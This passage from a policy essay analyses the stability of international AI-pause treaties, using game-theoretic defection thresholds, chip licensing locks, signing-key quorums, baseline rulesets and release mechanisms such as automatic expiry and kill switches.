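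Greater danger may also discourage the honest side from responding. Gan's game allows for this because an honest country can choose to keep waiting after it detects a violation. In the example, the risk of catastrophe is 20% if one country advances and 40% if both do. Joining the race is worth 1.0 to the honest country and waiting is worth 0.6, so it joins, and the violator has to take the threat of a race seriously. But if the risk of catastrophe when both advance rises above about 53%, waiting becomes the better choice. A violator that expected its rival to wait could go ahead with much less fear.

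Locks have a clearer advantage if a short violation could be decisive. In a verification-only treaty, P(W|D) would then be close to 1, however quickly the other side noticed. Aarne and Petrie accept that such a treaty would be unstable. A lock that held would limit the violator to the short burst of computing covered by its current licences.

### Where the model is too simple

Aarne and Petrie concede that it is unrealistic to value losing as badly as catastrophe, since a state would probably prefer conquest by another country to destruction by AI. Suppose losing is worth 0.5 instead of 0. The condition becomes:

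**(1 − P(doom)) × [P(W|D) × U(W) + (1 − P(W|D)) × 0.5] < 1**

In the main example, the threshold then falls from 0.74 to 0.61. A verification-based agreement could still pass if the other side responded quickly, but with much less room for delay.

The model also keeps P(doom) fixed, but a defector with a large lead could lower it by slowing down and putting more effort into safety. Defection would then be more attractive than the formula implies. This counts particularly against locks, because a state whose rivals are still locked would have the largest lead.

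The two sides may also be unequal. If one state already has an 80% chance of winning, the treaty fails in the main example because 0.80 is above the threshold of 0.74. The trailing state could offer concessions, such as a larger share of the treaty's benefits. If these raised the treaty's value to the leader from 1 to 1.2, the leader would stay, because defecting is worth only 1.35 × 0.8, or 1.08.

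A third state could make defection less tempting, because an open race among three equals would give the defector only about a one-in-three chance of winning. But the other two states might each wait for the other to take the risk of responding. The third state could also side with the defector, which matters a great deal if it holds a signing key.

Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that detection ends the treaty. Governments may argue over the evidence or settle for a protest. Koopmanschap and Barten stop their analysis at detection and don't specify what response would deter a violation. Suppose the defector has a 55% chance of winning if the other side responds at once and a 95% chance if it hesitates. The treaty in the main example is then stable only if the defector thinks a prompt response is at least 52% likely.

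An agreement might also survive a small violation. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the offender could rebuild trust by accepting more intrusive inspections for a while. But if the other parties discovered one secret data centre, they would wonder how many they had missed. A forgiving treaty would make small violations less risky for the offender.

Finally, Aarne and Petrie leave out the cost of monitoring. Gan includes it and finds that a treaty can become too expensive to keep. As compute grows during a pause, a follower that cheats catches up sooner, so the parties need more monitoring to deter it. In Gan's example, monitoring costs the parties more than the treaty is worth to them after 18.9 months. Halving the price of monitoring extends that limit to 31.8 months, while doubling the price rules out an agreement from the start. Joint commitments to safety research make the treaty more valuable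 to both sides, which extends the original limit to 25.5 months.

Gan counts only the money and resources spent on monitoring, not the secrets inspectors might learn. Even when the treaty is affordable, both countries may still race, because each will cheat if it expects the other to.

### Who signs the licences

Some designs try to lock the violator's chips while leaving everyone else free to respond. Whether this works depends on who holds the signing keys, and the violator will probably hold one.

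A treaty could let each government license its own chips, as long as it showed the others every licence it signed. The other governments would see the licences but couldn't veto them. Petrie and colleagues describe a version in which a signature from any one of several governments is enough. A defector could keep licensing its own chips after an open breakout. Before that, it could secretly license hidden chips, because a government can prove that it has issued a licence more easily than it can prove that it hasn't. This arrangement would help against thieves, but against a government that holds a key it would provide only verification.

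With a quorum, several governments have to sign each licence. Petrie suggests this as protection against stolen keys but leaves open who the signers should be. The number of signatures determines who can abuse the system. With five governments, the choices are:

| Signatures needed | Allies a violator needs to keep its chips running | Refusals needed to stop another member's chips |
|---|---|---|
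| 1 | None | Impossible |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

Requiring more signatures on a license makes it harder for a violator to license itself but easier for a few governments to cut off an honest member. Requiring three out of five is a reasonable compromise, because a lone defector could neither keep its own chips running nor stop anyone else's. With two allies, it could do both.

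No such compromise is possible if the United States and China hold the only two keys. If one signature is enough, each can license its own chips, and if both are required, each can shut down the other's. A state that has secretly defeated the locks on its own chips could then shut down its rival's and keep its own running. To reach a compromise, the two countries would have to give keys to outsiders and trust those outsiders in a crisis. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto over changes to the rules, and a government that worries about losing its data centres would probably want a veto over licences too.

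### Extensions and a guaranteed minimum

The number of signatures required also matters when governments extend rules that are about to expire. If one is enough, a defector can secretly keep the old rules for its own data centres. If nearly everyone has to sign, a defector can threaten to let all the chips shut down unless the others make concessions.

Chips could report which version of the rules they are running, but not if a state had hidden them and claimed they were lost. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each government's signing key inside a secure processor that numbers every signature. The details still need research, but this could stop a government from approving two conflicting sets of rules, though it wouldn't stop it from refusing to sign.

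A baseline ruleset would make refusal less damaging, because owners would keep a guaranteed minimum of computing power. Aarne and Petrie think a generous baseline might make extensions unnecessary. But a state that had defeated its own locks could still block new rules and leave its rivals without enough computing power for advanced research. Aarne and Petrie doubt that major states would accept that indefinitely.

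Someone also has to decide which programs the baseline allows. Petrie and colleagues warn that states could undermine the international rules if they could approve programs for themselves. A defector could then approve a forbidden training program as harmless. Since baseline approvals are meant to be permanent, the other states could not withdraw the approval.

### Releasing the other parties

A treaty could also release the other parties from their locks when one defects. But a chip cannot detect whether a foreign government has broken a treaty, so somebody has to sign the release. If the accuser can sign alone, any state can free itself with a false accusation. If neutral governments have to confirm the violation, the defector can dispute the evidence or persuade one of them to delay, and train its model in the meantime.

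Automatic expiry avoids that argument. If a state doesn't renew the binding commitments that Petrie and colleagues describe, its chips become unrestricted instead of shutting down. With 30-day commitments, the honest parties would have to wait at most 30 days after a defection for their own chips to become unrestricted. However, a defector that had already defeated its locks would act just after the others renewed, and one that hadn't could wait for its own commitment to run out.

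Petrie and colleagues also suggest that the parties could take turns, each committing a portion of its chips at a time. A state that let its rival go first and then broke its promise would gain an advantage of only one batch of chips.

Plan A's threat to destroy new chips if the deal breaks down is a harsher way to reduce the reward for defection. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, calls the result a stalemate, because a state can destroy its rival's computing power only if it is willing to lose its own. If the chips are destroyed by a kill switch, a state that secretly disabled the switch in its own chips could destroy its rival's without losing its own. Mistakes with a switch that permanently destroys chips are therefore more dangerous than mistakes with an expiring licence, which the issuer can renew. Plan A's other option, putting the data centres in third countries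 within the rival's military reach, is harder to defeat in secret. The owner would have to move the chips or defend the buildings, and either would be much easier to notice than a change in firmware.
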